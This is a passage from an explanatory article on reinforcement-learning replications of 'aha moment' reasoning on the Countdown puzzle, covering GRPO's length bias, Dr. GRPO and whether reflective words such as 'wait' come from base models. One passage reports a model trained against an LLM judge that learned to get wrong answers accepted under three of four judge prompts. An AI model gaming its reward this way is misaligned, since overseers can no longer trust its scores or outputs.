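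The expression in the first line, 55 + 39 − 16, was already correct, since it equals 78. But the model added 55 and 39 to get 84 instead of 94, which gave it a total of 68, and it correctly judged that to be below the target. Two lines later it tried the same sum in another order, 55 − 16 = 39 and then 39 + 39 = 78, and got both steps right.

The response contains a retry and a check, and both affected the outcome. The model found a working combination on its first line but got the arithmetic wrong, and the retry let it redo the calculation. A count of attempts that led to a correct answer would include this response as a success for search, although the retry only corrected the arithmetic.

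The other two late responses are longer lists with similar problems. For 21, 5 and 40 with target 24, the model writes eight lines up to and including the answer, 5 + 40 − 21, and four of them have the wrong result. For instance, it gives 21 − 5 − 40 as −15. The true value is −24, so reversing every sign would have produced the solution. It also correctly gives 40 × 5 ÷ 21 as 9.52, but later gives 5 × 40 ÷ 21 as 4.76.

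For 75, 99, 62 and 34 and the target 72, the model again needs eight lines. Two repeat earlier lines in a different order, and one has an arithmetic error, giving 58 for a sum that equals 52. The model calls the result "too high", although both 58 and 52 are below 72. This mistake doesn't affect the outcome because the model rejects the line anyway.

By a hand count, 6 of the 19 lines in the three late responses have the wrong result. The model rejected all six, but Schmid printed only successful responses, which his script saved in a separate file, so a response in which the model accepted a wrong sum would not appear.

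### Why the model might stop arguing and start listing

Part of the explanation is that the search can be small. Seven of the eight answers Schmid printed use only addition and subtraction. With only those two operations, there are eight ways to assign plus and minus signs to three numbers. Reversing every sign only changes the sign of the total, so four lines cover every possibility. For four numbers, eight lines are enough. In the last example above, the model tried six of those eight.

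A list works well for so few candidates. Each attempt takes about one line, whereas the early responses often contain several sentences on why a number looks promising. An extra attempt can improve the odds of ending with a correct equation, but a remark such as "this combination seems promising" helps only if it leads to a better next attempt, and in the early responses it often doesn't.

The reward also penalizes wrongly accepting a sum more than wrongly rejecting a solution. Accepting a wrong sum ends the response with an incorrect answer, but after rejecting a correct one, the model may try the same sum again in another order, as it did with 39, 16 and 55. Training therefore pushes the model harder to get the accepted line right than the discarded ones, which may be why lists with so many errors can still score well.

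Schmid offered his own guesses about the change. He introduced them as three but listed four:

1. The model may be too small or too weak, since DeepSeek had stressed the need for a strong base model.
2. The reward may be poorly designed, so that the model exploits it. He suggested requiring a certain proportion of words to numbers.
3. Training only on Countdown may lead the model to the most effective way of solving Countdown.
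4. The training may have been too short. DeepSeek had trained for more than 8,000 steps.

The third guess fits the evidence best. The second is close, but "hack" is the wrong word, because trying combinations until one works is a legitimate way to solve the puzzle. It only looks like a fault to someone who wanted prose. A word requirement would probably produce more words, but they might not help solve the puzzle.

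The Stanford run supports this reading. Gandhi and colleagues saw their Qwen model make the same kind of change late in training. Earlier it would note in words that a product such as 8 × 35 was 280 and that this was too high. Later it simply tried one solution after another until it reached the right one, without commenting on its own work. That run started from a base model and used PPO, so neither Schmid's instruct model nor GRPO can be essential to the change. The match is not exact, since some of Mini-R1's late responses keep their short verdicts. (The phrase "this works" later became useful to researchers who wanted to find where in the network a model recognises a solution.)

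The two runs can't rule out the first guess, though, because both used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A larger model, or one from another family, might keep its prose if its remarks about which numbers to try were good enough to help.

Lian reported the opposite order. By step 80, his model was listing sums with comments such as "too high again", using only addition and subtraction. After step 300, it wrote its reasoning in sentences, which he interpreted as a move from brute force to human-like thinking. In his example, the numbers are 39, 72 and 95, and the target is 62. The model's output identifies 95 as the largest number, subtracts 72 to get 23, then adds 39 to get 62.

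This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Lian illustrated each stage with a single response. He described backtracking in the later stage, but the model in his example succeeds on its first attempt. In another response, where the model must make 61 from 59, 42 and 44, it writes that addition and subtraction will probably help, then gives the correct answer, 59 − 42 + 44, without writing out any attempts.

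Lian's settings may also have made a difference. With only two responses per puzzle, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. This is a much coarser training signal than groups of eight provide. Lian also kept the drift penalty at 0.04, 40 times Schmid's final weight. The stronger pull towards the original instruct model may have preserved more of its conversational style.

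Lian's paper includes a failed aha moment, which Schmid's tutorial does not. In a puzzle with the target 36, the model writes, "But wait, we need 61, not 63", and changes its equation to (84 − 24) − (63 − 2), which equals −1. The equation also leaves out 16, which the model had just called one of the given numbers. The "Hey, wait" response also contains a reflective phrase followed by a revised equation, but its equation is correct. Lian concluded that such moments do not guarantee a correct answer.

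### Missing measurements

None of the write-ups includes results from repeated runs of the same experiment with different random seeds. The seed determines which puzzles and responses the model sees, and small differences early in training can grow. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether the change from prose to lists is a regular feature of training on Countdown or varies between runs, and Lian's reversed order is a reason to think it might vary.

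Pan, Schmid, the McGill group and Lian also did not publish counts of retries or checks. Counting them would not have been hard, at least for Mini-R1, because Schmid's script saved random samples of all responses as well as the successful ones, and he released a copy of the model from every 25th step. Someone could give each copy the same puzzles, extract the equations from its responses, and count how many distinct combinations it tried, how often it repeated one and how often it rejected a correct one. The last two counts would be particularly informative, given how often both behaviors occur in the eight responses he printed.

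The most serious gap is that none of these reports compares the trained model with the untrained one on Countdown. *TinyZero*'s claim that the model "develops" these abilities implies that it lacked them before, and the only support for this in the published accounts is the description of the early outputs as dummy answers. But a model can look incompetent simply because it hasn't yet learned the answer format. Schmid's earliest success rate is from step 100, and his earliest printed responses are from somewhere in the first 200 steps, when the model had already had plenty of practice. Kazemnejad and colleagues supplied a notebook for comparing different versions of their model, so a reader could run the test, but their README reports no result from it. Lian compared his trained and untrained models on five other tests but not on Countdown.

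## Why did responses first get shorter and then longer?

In TinyZero and in Sea AI Lab's replication, the average response got shorter early in training and later grew quickly, while the reward kept rising. Two ordinary causes account for much of the growth, which many people took to be the aha moment. First, once a model has learned the answer format, it can increase its reward only by solving more puzzles, and extra attempts make responses longer. Second, GRPO divides each response's update by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

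A rise in response length does not by itself show more reflection, because length increases whether the model tries a new combination, repeats an old one or writes a paragraph of hesitation. The aha reading was appealing because DeepSeek had described R1-Zero's longer responses as extra thinking time and had published an example of reflection from the same model. Any training program can also plot length, whereas counting real retries takes work.

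### What happened at step 88

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with GRPO and looked beyond the average response length. They sorted the responses by reward into unreadable, well-formed but wrong, and correct, and examined the number and length of responses in each group.

Until step 88, the format reward dominated, since finishing within the token limit and putting any answer in the tags is much easier than solving the puzzle. Training suppressed the long, unsuccessful responses, and the average length dropped sharply.

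Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that untrained Qwen2.5 models tend to guess one expression after another until they run out of tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model got about 5% of its answers right on three-number puzzles and 1% on four-number ones. Before training shortened them, many responses were probably long because the model had failed to stop.

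A made-up example shows why stopping early earns more reward at first. Suppose 4% of a model's long attempts are correct, 46% end in a well-formed wrong answer and the rest run out of tokens. Their average reward is 0.04 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.1 = 0.086, while a model that skips the reasoning and guesses in the right format gets at least 0.1. Now suppose the model has learned to finish, so that 15% of its long attempts are correct and 75% are well-formed but wrong. Their average reward rises to 0.225, which is more than a blind guess gets, since a guess succeeds only once in 64 tries on a puzzle like the one with 19, 36, 55 and 7.

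Liu and colleagues report that from step 88 the model began to earn the full reward by retrying more, and its correct responses became longer. Retrying can greatly improve the chance of success. A model that picked paths at random on that same puzzle and always recognised a solution would succeed about 1.6% of the time with one attempt, 27% with 20 attempts and 54% with 50. At 20 tokens per attempt, 50 attempts would take 1,000 tokens.

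The model also produced more verbose reflection that did not lead to a correct answer. Liu and colleagues treat this as a side effect that contributed to the surge in average length. That is plausible, since GRPO reinforces all of a successful response, including any pointless remarks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues state that responses grew because training optimised a well-designed reward, not because self-reflection emerged. They still link the extra length to retrying in their account of step 88, but they dispute the word "emerged" because they had already seen retries in base models. Their evidence for the retries is indirect, since the published plots show the sizes and lengths of the three groups but do not count attempts. The plots also come from a single run, so step 88 is best read as the turning point of that run, with no special meaning for others.

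### Runs in which the reasoning never came back

Responses do not always get longer again. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown with the same three reward levels, and many of their smaller models got stuck after their responses shortened. Once a 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned to earn the format reward, it answered without any reasoning and its responses became very short. In some runs, reasoning later returned and response length jumped, but in others the model kept guessing.

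Park and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model didn't learn this shortcut. They suggest this is because it could already solve enough puzzles to earn more than the shortcut's 0.1 reward.

Two changes affected whether the small models escaped. One was sampling 16 responses per puzzle at the start of training instead of 4. This probably helped because GRPO can favour correct answers only if at least one of the sampled responses is correct. At an accuracy of 1%, that happens about 4% of the time with 4 responses and about 15% with 16.

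The other was the choice of puzzles. Even with the larger starting groups, all three runs on three-number puzzles failed to escape, while all three on four-number puzzles succeeded. All three runs also failed when the researchers left out the hardest arithmetic shapes, which subtract a three-number expression from a single number or divide the number by it. Easy puzzles therefore did not help the model start reasoning again. Park and colleagues argue that it needs some puzzles on which varied, exploratory responses earn a high reward.

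These results support the reward-based explanation. Longer reasoning came back only when the model found correct answers that training could reinforce. If enough steps of reinforcement learning were sufficient to make responses longer, the stuck runs should have recovered too.

### GRPO's division by length

The second cause is how the training algorithm, GRPO, weights tokens. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published six weeks after the Countdown analysis, Liu and colleagues pointed out that GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each response. In effect, it divides the response's advantage by its length, so each token in a long response has less effect on the update.

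The advantages from the earlier TinyZero example show the size of the effect:

| Response | Advantage | Per token, 100 tokens | Per token, 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.62 | +0.0262 | +0.0033 |
| Well-formed but wrong | −0.28 | −0.0028 | −0.00035 |
| No readable answer | −0.60 | −0.0060 | −0.00075 |

Training therefore lowers the probability of each token in the short wrong answer eight times as strongly as in the long one, even though both get the same reward. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers tend to become longer. Correct answers tend to become shorter, because training raises the probability of each token more strongly in the short ones.

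The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that dividing by a response's token count gives every response equal weight in the update. Without this division, an 800-token response would count eight times as much as a 100-token one with the same advantage.

Researchers disagree about how much the bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that its effect in GRPO is small, because the pushes from good and bad responses roughly balance in each step. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that compares the probabilities of whole responses instead of single tokens. In GSPO, good responses dominate the update, and the bias makes responses shorter.

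GRPO does not always lengthen responses either. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), which used GRPO to train a model to reason about computer code, the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 while responses became shorter. Many responses had been running past the length limit, and training discouraged this. Something similar happened in the first 88 steps of the Countdown run, where responses shrank even though standard GRPO divides by length from the first update. The division can add to the later growth, but it can't explain why responses started getting longer when they did.

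### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of the response length, and it no longer divides by the group's standard deviation.

In the TinyZero example, a well-formed wrong answer then has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.1875 = −0.0875. Dividing by a constant of 1,024 gives each of its tokens about −0.000085, whether the response has 100 tokens or 800. A higher learning rate can make up for the smaller numbers.

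To test the change, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under both versions, responses grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, the GRPO model's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five mathematics tests, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, with no loss of accuracy. They saw a similar difference with a Llama model that had extra training on mathematics. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning.

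The comparison suggests that the early growth was mostly real and that much of the later growth came from the algorithm. However, it covers only mathematics problems, and Liu and colleagues plot the difference in length without stating its size.

### The same flaw in PPO code

TinyZero's training script used PPO, whose formula doesn't divide by response length. But Liu and colleagues examined five public code bases that implement PPO and found that all five did so anyway. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text sample has the same fixed length, so the division is harmless.

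One of the five was verl, the library on which Pan's team built TinyZero, so the same concern applies to TinyZero's PPO runs. However, Liu and colleagues checked the library rather than TinyZero's own copy of the code, and they did not measure how much the flaw affected TinyZero's response lengths. The other four were trl, OpenRLHF, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, so several of the best-known reports of growing responses came from code with this problem.

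### Countdown with the corrected loss

He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, ran the comparison on Countdown, using TinyZero's puzzles and a reward of 1 or 0 with nothing for format. They tested on 1,000 held-out puzzles, sampling eight responses to each, and reported the best accuracy each method reached during training:

| Model and token limit | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 3,072 tokens | 81.1% | 75.5% |
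| Qwen2.5-3B, 8,192 tokens | 87.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3,072 tokens | 82.7% | 80.9% |

The correction made things worse in all three settings. He and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the update from a long response sums contributions from more tokens and so varies more from sample to sample. Countdown responses often ran past the limit, and under Dr. GRPO these responses had a large influence on the update. Training became less stable, with sudden drops in accuracy.

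The paper's own method, VL Norm, keeps GRPO's relative weights for long and short responses within a group but stops the overall update from shrinking as responses get longer. It reached 84.7% and 89.8% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 82.1% with the larger one. So removing the division has a drawback on Countdown, even if it treats long and short wrong answers more evenly.

The paper doesn't report response lengths for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the growth on Countdown the correction would remove. Park and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in their main runs, and reasoning still returned in some of them. When they put the division back, responses became longer and final performance fell. At least some of the length in standard GRPO runs on Countdown therefore comes from the formula and does not help solve puzzles.

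### Length without reflective phrases

Longer responses were not necessarily a sign of more reflection. Liu and colleagues tracked reflective phrases in a separate run that trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 competition mathematics problems. Response length fell for about 1,700 updates and then began to rise, much as it had on Countdown, but the total number of reflective phrases did not follow the same path.

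Longer texts contain more of almost any phrase, so the two curves should have moved together even if the model's habits had stayed the same. The mismatch is some evidence against using length as a measure of reflection. But the run was still in progress when they published these results. Their phrase list would also miss any extra searching the model did without reflective phrases, such as listing equation after equation, as Mini-R1 did late in training.

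### A model that judged its own answers

Responses also got longer when a language model replaced the checking program. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with GRPO, using a fixed copy of the same model to mark each answer correct or incorrect. The copy was given only the text inside the answer tags, so the model being trained could not influence the marking with a long explanation.

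Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge. Under three of them, the model eventually learned to get wrong answers accepted. Under the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20% over the baseline, as did a model trained with an ordinary checker. Average response length grew at a similar rate in both of these runs. Simonds and colleagues attribute this growth to the emergence of search.

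Search is a plausible explanation for the growth, since both models were earning rewards for solving more puzzles. But both runs used GRPO, so any bias in the algorithm toward longer responses would have affected both. The matching curves show that growth doesn't depend on having a perfect checker, though they don't show whether the extra text was useful attempts or padding.

### How much of the growth was useful?

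The length bias should produce long wrong responses, but on Countdown, wrong responses would tend to be longer than correct ones even without it. A model that stops when it finds a solution writes short responses to puzzles it solves quickly and keeps going on the ones it can't solve. Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect responses therefore doesn't isolate the bias. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that wrong responses also tend to be longer than correct ones in a Qwen3 model trained with GRPO.

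Even R1-Zero's response lengths are hard to interpret in this way. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics problems and found that correct and incorrect responses had both become about eight times as long. If the bias had mainly lengthened incorrect responses, they should have grown by a larger factor than correct ones. But R1-Zero solved many problems that the base model got wrong, so the correct and incorrect groups no longer contained the same problems.

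He and colleagues' experiments with token limits are more informative. When they raised the limit for the 3-billion-parameter model from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose by about 4 to 6 percentage points under all five methods they compared. The extra length clearly helps in some Countdown responses, although the higher limit also changed what the model was trained on.

The same experiments show that length can change for reasons unrelated to skill. In further runs with DAPO, another variant of GRPO, He and colleagues tried two ways of handling responses that ran over the length limit. Leaving them out of the update produced the longest responses and penalising them produced the shortest, but neither improved accuracy.

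On this evidence, Countdown responses probably started getting longer mostly because of real retrying, since the change came when correct answers began to earn reward and the correct responses themselves became longer. Growth that continues after accuracy has levelled off is much more suspect. Nobody can yet say how much each cause contributed in the original runs. That would require response lengths from Countdown runs with and without the correction, and a count of the distinct combinations tried in each response.

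## Were the reflective phrases already in the base models?

Most of the reflective phrases were already in the base models. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek base models wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again" on mathematics problems, though probably not often. But the most famous reflective word, "wait", was almost absent from the Qwen2.5 base models and usually stayed absent when they were trained on rewards alone. Most models that write "wait" learned it from text they had been trained to imitate.

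### The Sea AI Lab test

Liu and colleagues selected 500 questions evenly across the subjects and five difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They gave the questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families. For each model they tried R1-Zero's prompt and one from another replication, SimpleRL-Zero, and kept whichever the model followed better. Neither prompt includes an instruction to recheck anything.

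They sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.0. Temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours likely tokens. Near 0 the software almost always takes the most probable token, and at 1.0 it follows the model's own probabilities. That makes 500 × 8 × 10 = 40,000 responses, in which they found these phrases:

| Base model | Reflective phrases found |
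|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen2.5-Math models | rethink, recheck, try again, let's correct it, verify the steps again |
| Rho-Math-7B | recheck, re-evaluate, check again, try again |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | let's try again, let's think again |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none |

People checked that the phrases on the list suggested reflection. They left out "wait" because a base model can produce it while rambling. Liu, Chen and colleagues described the result as an aha moment "at epoch 0", before training starts, in every model family except Llama 3.

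The reflective phrases became more common at higher temperatures, and the Qwen2.5 models produced them most often. Liu and colleagues also gave the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B a question that the SimpleRL-Zero team had used to show self-correction after training, and the model corrected itself before any such training.

### How rare were the phrases?

The study shows how often each phrase occurred only as bars on a logarithmic scale, without giving the numbers. If the axis starts at 1, a phrase that occurs 1,000 times has a bar only three times as tall as one that occurs 10 times. The chart shows that the phrases exist, but it makes rare ones look more common than they are.

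The other chart shows how many of the 500 questions led each model to reflect. This count can also make rare reflection look common, because a question counts if just one of its eight responses contains reflection, at least under the rule in Liu and colleagues' follow-up paper.

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found reflection in about 0.6% of cases, equivalent to three responses in 500, when the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered MATH-500, a standard test of 500 MATH problems. If a model reflected in 0.6% of its responses and had eight tries at each question, about 4.7% of questions, or roughly 24 out of 500, would get at least one reflective response.

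Their printed example is not very convincing either. The model writes a numbered solution whose eighth step begins "Reconsider the relationship between geometric and arithmetic subsequences". That step could be a response to a mistake or just the next item in an outline. The model's final answer is 2, but the correct answer is 504.

Zhu and colleagues then raised the rate of reflection by taking solutions from a model trained on reasoning examples, cutting them off just before a word such as "wait", and having the base model continue. Reflection appeared in 18.6% of its continuations. The base model can evidently produce reflection when continuing such text, but it seldom writes text that leads to reflection. It may also have been partly matching the reasoning model's style.

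*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models a flawed line of reasoning followed by "Wait," and found that they could respond by recognising the error, even partway through pretraining. This is evidence that models can correct mistakes when cued, but it reveals little about how often they would produce the cue themselves.

### R1-Zero's own starting point

The first Sea AI Lab test did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had started from. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues therefore ran it on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt. They reported "a decent amount" of self-reflection, but again gave a chart instead of a rate in the text.

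They printed three examples:

- On a trigonometry problem, the model writes "Aha!" when it notices a useful identity. This announces a new idea, and the model doesn't go back over anything.
- On a question about Pascal's triangle, it writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The formula that follows, for the number of entries in the first *n* rows, is correct.
- On a word problem, it finds that an equation has no valid solution, suggests checking for an error and proposes to verify the conditions of the problem again.

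The second and third examples refute the claim that R1-Zero's training created this kind of language from nothing. They are consistent with DeepSeek's count of "wait", because a word the base model already uses can still become far more common during training.

The base model could have picked up reflective phrases from the reasoning traces in its training data, which are worked solutions that include the thinking behind the answer.

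Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found reflection more often in its responses than in the base model's. They don't report a rate adjusted for length, so R1-Zero's much longer responses may explain some of the increase.

### Qwen2.5 without a prompt template

The same paper raises a different doubt about the small replications, nearly all of which started from Qwen2.5. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template that describes a conversation or marks where the answer should begin, so that a base model answers the question instead of adding more questions. Liu and colleagues removed the template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question. The Qwen2.5 models they tested answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the paper describes it as a nearly pure base model.

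The Qwen2.5-Math models also solved more problems that way. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| No template | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Accuracy was about 60% higher when the model saw only the question than when it first saw four worked examples, the usual method. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba pretrained these models on texts that joined questions with their answers, so a bare question would look like the start of a familiar kind of document. Alibaba has disclosed that it used question-and-answer pairs from chat models to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math, but the joined format is a guess.

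If the guess is right, these base models have already had something close to supervised fine-tuning, which would weaken the contrast between TinyZero's base models and Mini-R1's instruct model. Starting from a Qwen2.5 base model skips the official instruction tuning, but the model may still have learned from some of the same kinds of worked solutions and corrections. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained ten base models from several families, also cautions that the Qwen2.5 base models may be unrepresentative because they are already strong at following instructions and at self-reflection.

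Its results also complicate the sceptical reading, because the researchers report seeing an aha moment, which they define by behaviours such as verification, in small models outside the Qwen family. The reported behaviour therefore isn't confined to one company's models, though the other base models may also have had it before training.

### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled responses to MATH-500 problems and counted occurrences of "wait", in every spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They treated a rate below 0.05, or one in 20,000 tokens, as near absence.

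The main result covers 18 R1-Zero-style runs from nine base models that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In one of those 17, Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model, it occurred 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens.

The table compares several training routes, with "wait" given per 1,000 tokens:

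| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" before | "Wait" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Rewards only, from Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rewards only | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Rewards only | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning traces, from Qwen2.5-32B | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 | 3.25 |
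| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 | 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Rewards only, from the finished base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |

The two models built from Qwen2.5-32B reached similar accuracy, but only the one trained to imitate reasoning traces regularly wrote "wait". Of 14 models fine-tuned on such traces from a starting model that didn't use the word, 13 started using it. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, mostly began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead.

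OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, so Kou and colleagues could track the use of "wait" in a single model from the start. The word was almost absent throughout the main pretraining stage. Its frequency rose about a hundredfold during mid-training, a later stage that used a selected mix of data, in this case including thinking traces. It isn't possible to tell from the checkpoints which texts caused the increase.

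Kou and colleagues report a starting score of 16.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model with no template, taking the most probable token at each step. Much of the 59-point gain could therefore be recovery from an unsuitable prompt and noisy sampling. Kou and colleagues also note that the template lowered the starting score for Open-Reasoner-Zero. If a model improves mainly by learning to use the prompt, that improvement requires little use of "wait", so the large median gain is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems.

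### The exception

The word "wait" emerged in only one run, General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens. Most of these uses were self-corrections at the beginning of a sentence, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." Kou and colleagues also found the word under other sampling settings, at rates from 0.14 to 0.37 per 1,000 tokens, so the result wasn't limited to one test.

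They suggest that the word was latent in the base model. Qwen3's developers used a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data late in pretraining, but it is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces. Two further runs were inconclusive. The same training recipe on a larger Qwen3 model ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run from the 4-billion-parameter base model briefly reached 0.08 and then fell back to 0.03.

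Reinforcement learning samples enough text that a word that occurs once in 434,190 tokens can still appear during training. A training step with 1,000 responses of 500 tokens each would contain it about once. If that response scored well, the update would make the word slightly more likely, and the effect could build up over many steps. A test that finds no occurrences also doesn't show that a model would never write the word during training. Qwen2.5-32B produced none in 424,454 tokens, which is compatible with a true rate of about one in 140,000.

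These tests can show at most that a phrase is nearly absent from a base model. The exception shows that rewards can turn an extremely rare word into one the model uses occasionally, but not that they created a new word.

### Two studies, different words

The two main results are compatible because they count different words. Liu and colleagues found reflective phrases in the Qwen2.5 base models, but excluded "wait" from their count. Kou and colleagues based their main result on "wait" alone, the best-known of these phrases, and found that it was nearly absent from the base models. The same Qwen2.5-Math model can occasionally write "recheck" and almost never write "wait".

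Kou and colleagues checked their own GRPO runs from Qwen2.5-Math for substitute sentence openings such as "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". Of the openings on their list, "however" was almost the only one left. The list didn't include "try again" or "rethink", and they counted only words at the beginning of a sentence, so we can't tell from their results whether the phrases that Liu and colleagues found became more or less common.

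"Wait" was also an unreliable sign of reflection in base models. Annotators read 27 occurrences of the word from OLMo-3's main pretraining stage and judged only 2 to be reflective. After mid-training, they judged 15 of 27 to be reflective. Some of the others may be ordinary uses, such as a person in a word problem waiting for a bus. Leaving "wait" out of a test of base models was sensible, but the test then omitted the word that DeepSeek's later account of the aha moment relied on.

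### Present before training, but changed by it

If a phrase already appears in the base model's output, training did not invent it. Training could still have changed how often the phrase appears, when it appears, or whether it helps.

Reflective phrases became more frequent in some runs and less frequent in others. In the OLMo-3 run, "wait" rose from about 5 to a peak of 17 per 1,000 tokens, then fell to about 12. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own GRPO recipe and no drift penalty, "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting rate.

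*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found a similar split for "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate". The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, already used these words on mathematics tests. When trained on a single problem, it used them more often late in the run. When it was trained on about 1,200 problems, their use and the response length declined slightly.

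*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for changes of strategy within responses from Qwen2.5 and Llama models trained with GRPO. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, these changes did not become more frequent over training.

Reinforcement learning can remove a reflective word. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions in which sentences began with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never wrote the word in about 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

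The word disappeared just as completely when the researchers raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192 and counted only finished responses. So although nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had run past the original limit, a GRPO penalty on long responses probably doesn't explain the disappearance. The rewards evidently don't inherently favor reflective language.

Reinforcement learning can also change when a model writes "wait". Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partly finished solutions, each in a correct version and a version with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. In the base model, it appeared after 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%.

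The gap between the two rates grew from about 27 to 48 points, so the word had become a better sign of an error, though it also appeared slightly more often than before when nothing was wrong. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that training can make an inherited phrase more useful. But it comes from one training run of one model, and the test covers only inserted arithmetic errors. It doesn't show whether reflection leads to more correct answers.

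### What keyword counts get wrong

A keyword count can include phrases that aren't reflective. In their follow-up, Liu and colleagues dropped "wait" and "try again" because they produced too many false matches, although "try again" had been one of the main phrases in their first test. They kept 15 terms, including "recheck", "reconsider" and "double-check".

The shorter list still produced false matches. One response about multiples of 23 and 89 contains an instruction to increase a number *k* "and check again", which matches the list but is an ordinary step in the method. Llama-3.1-8B produced no reflective phrases in the first test, but according to the follow-up, Llama models frequently write "think again". Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the first result doesn't firmly establish that Llama lacks these phrases.

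The count can also change with the sampling settings. The final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. One of the model's solutions uses the word 36 times, including in the sentence "Wait, 2 is 2/1," where there was nothing to correct.

For Countdown, the more serious problem is that keyword counts miss reflection that doesn't use set phrases. To catch it, Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses, then used each method to filter out the other's errors. They print one supposed error by the judge, on a problem about finding the largest multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500. The model tries 496, rejects it after finding that it isn't a multiple of 3, then tries 492 and confirms that it works.

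This response proposes a candidate, tests it, rejects it and tries another, which is what retrying and checking look like on Countdown. Liu and colleagues nevertheless say it contains no reflection, and their keyword filter removes it because it has none of the 15 terms. Mini-R1's list for 39, 16 and 55 also has none of them, so the filter would remove it as well.

### What automated judges get wrong

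A language model can label behaviour without relying on fixed phrases, and both *SimpleRL-Zoo* and Gandhi and colleagues used judges of this kind. Kou and colleagues tested two judges against a panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training. The annotators read 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and a late checkpoint of its reinforcement learning run, without knowing what the judges had decided, and agreed on which ones revised an earlier step. The percentages below are weighted to reflect how common each type of sentence was:

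| Who labelled the sentences | Revisions before training | Revisions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

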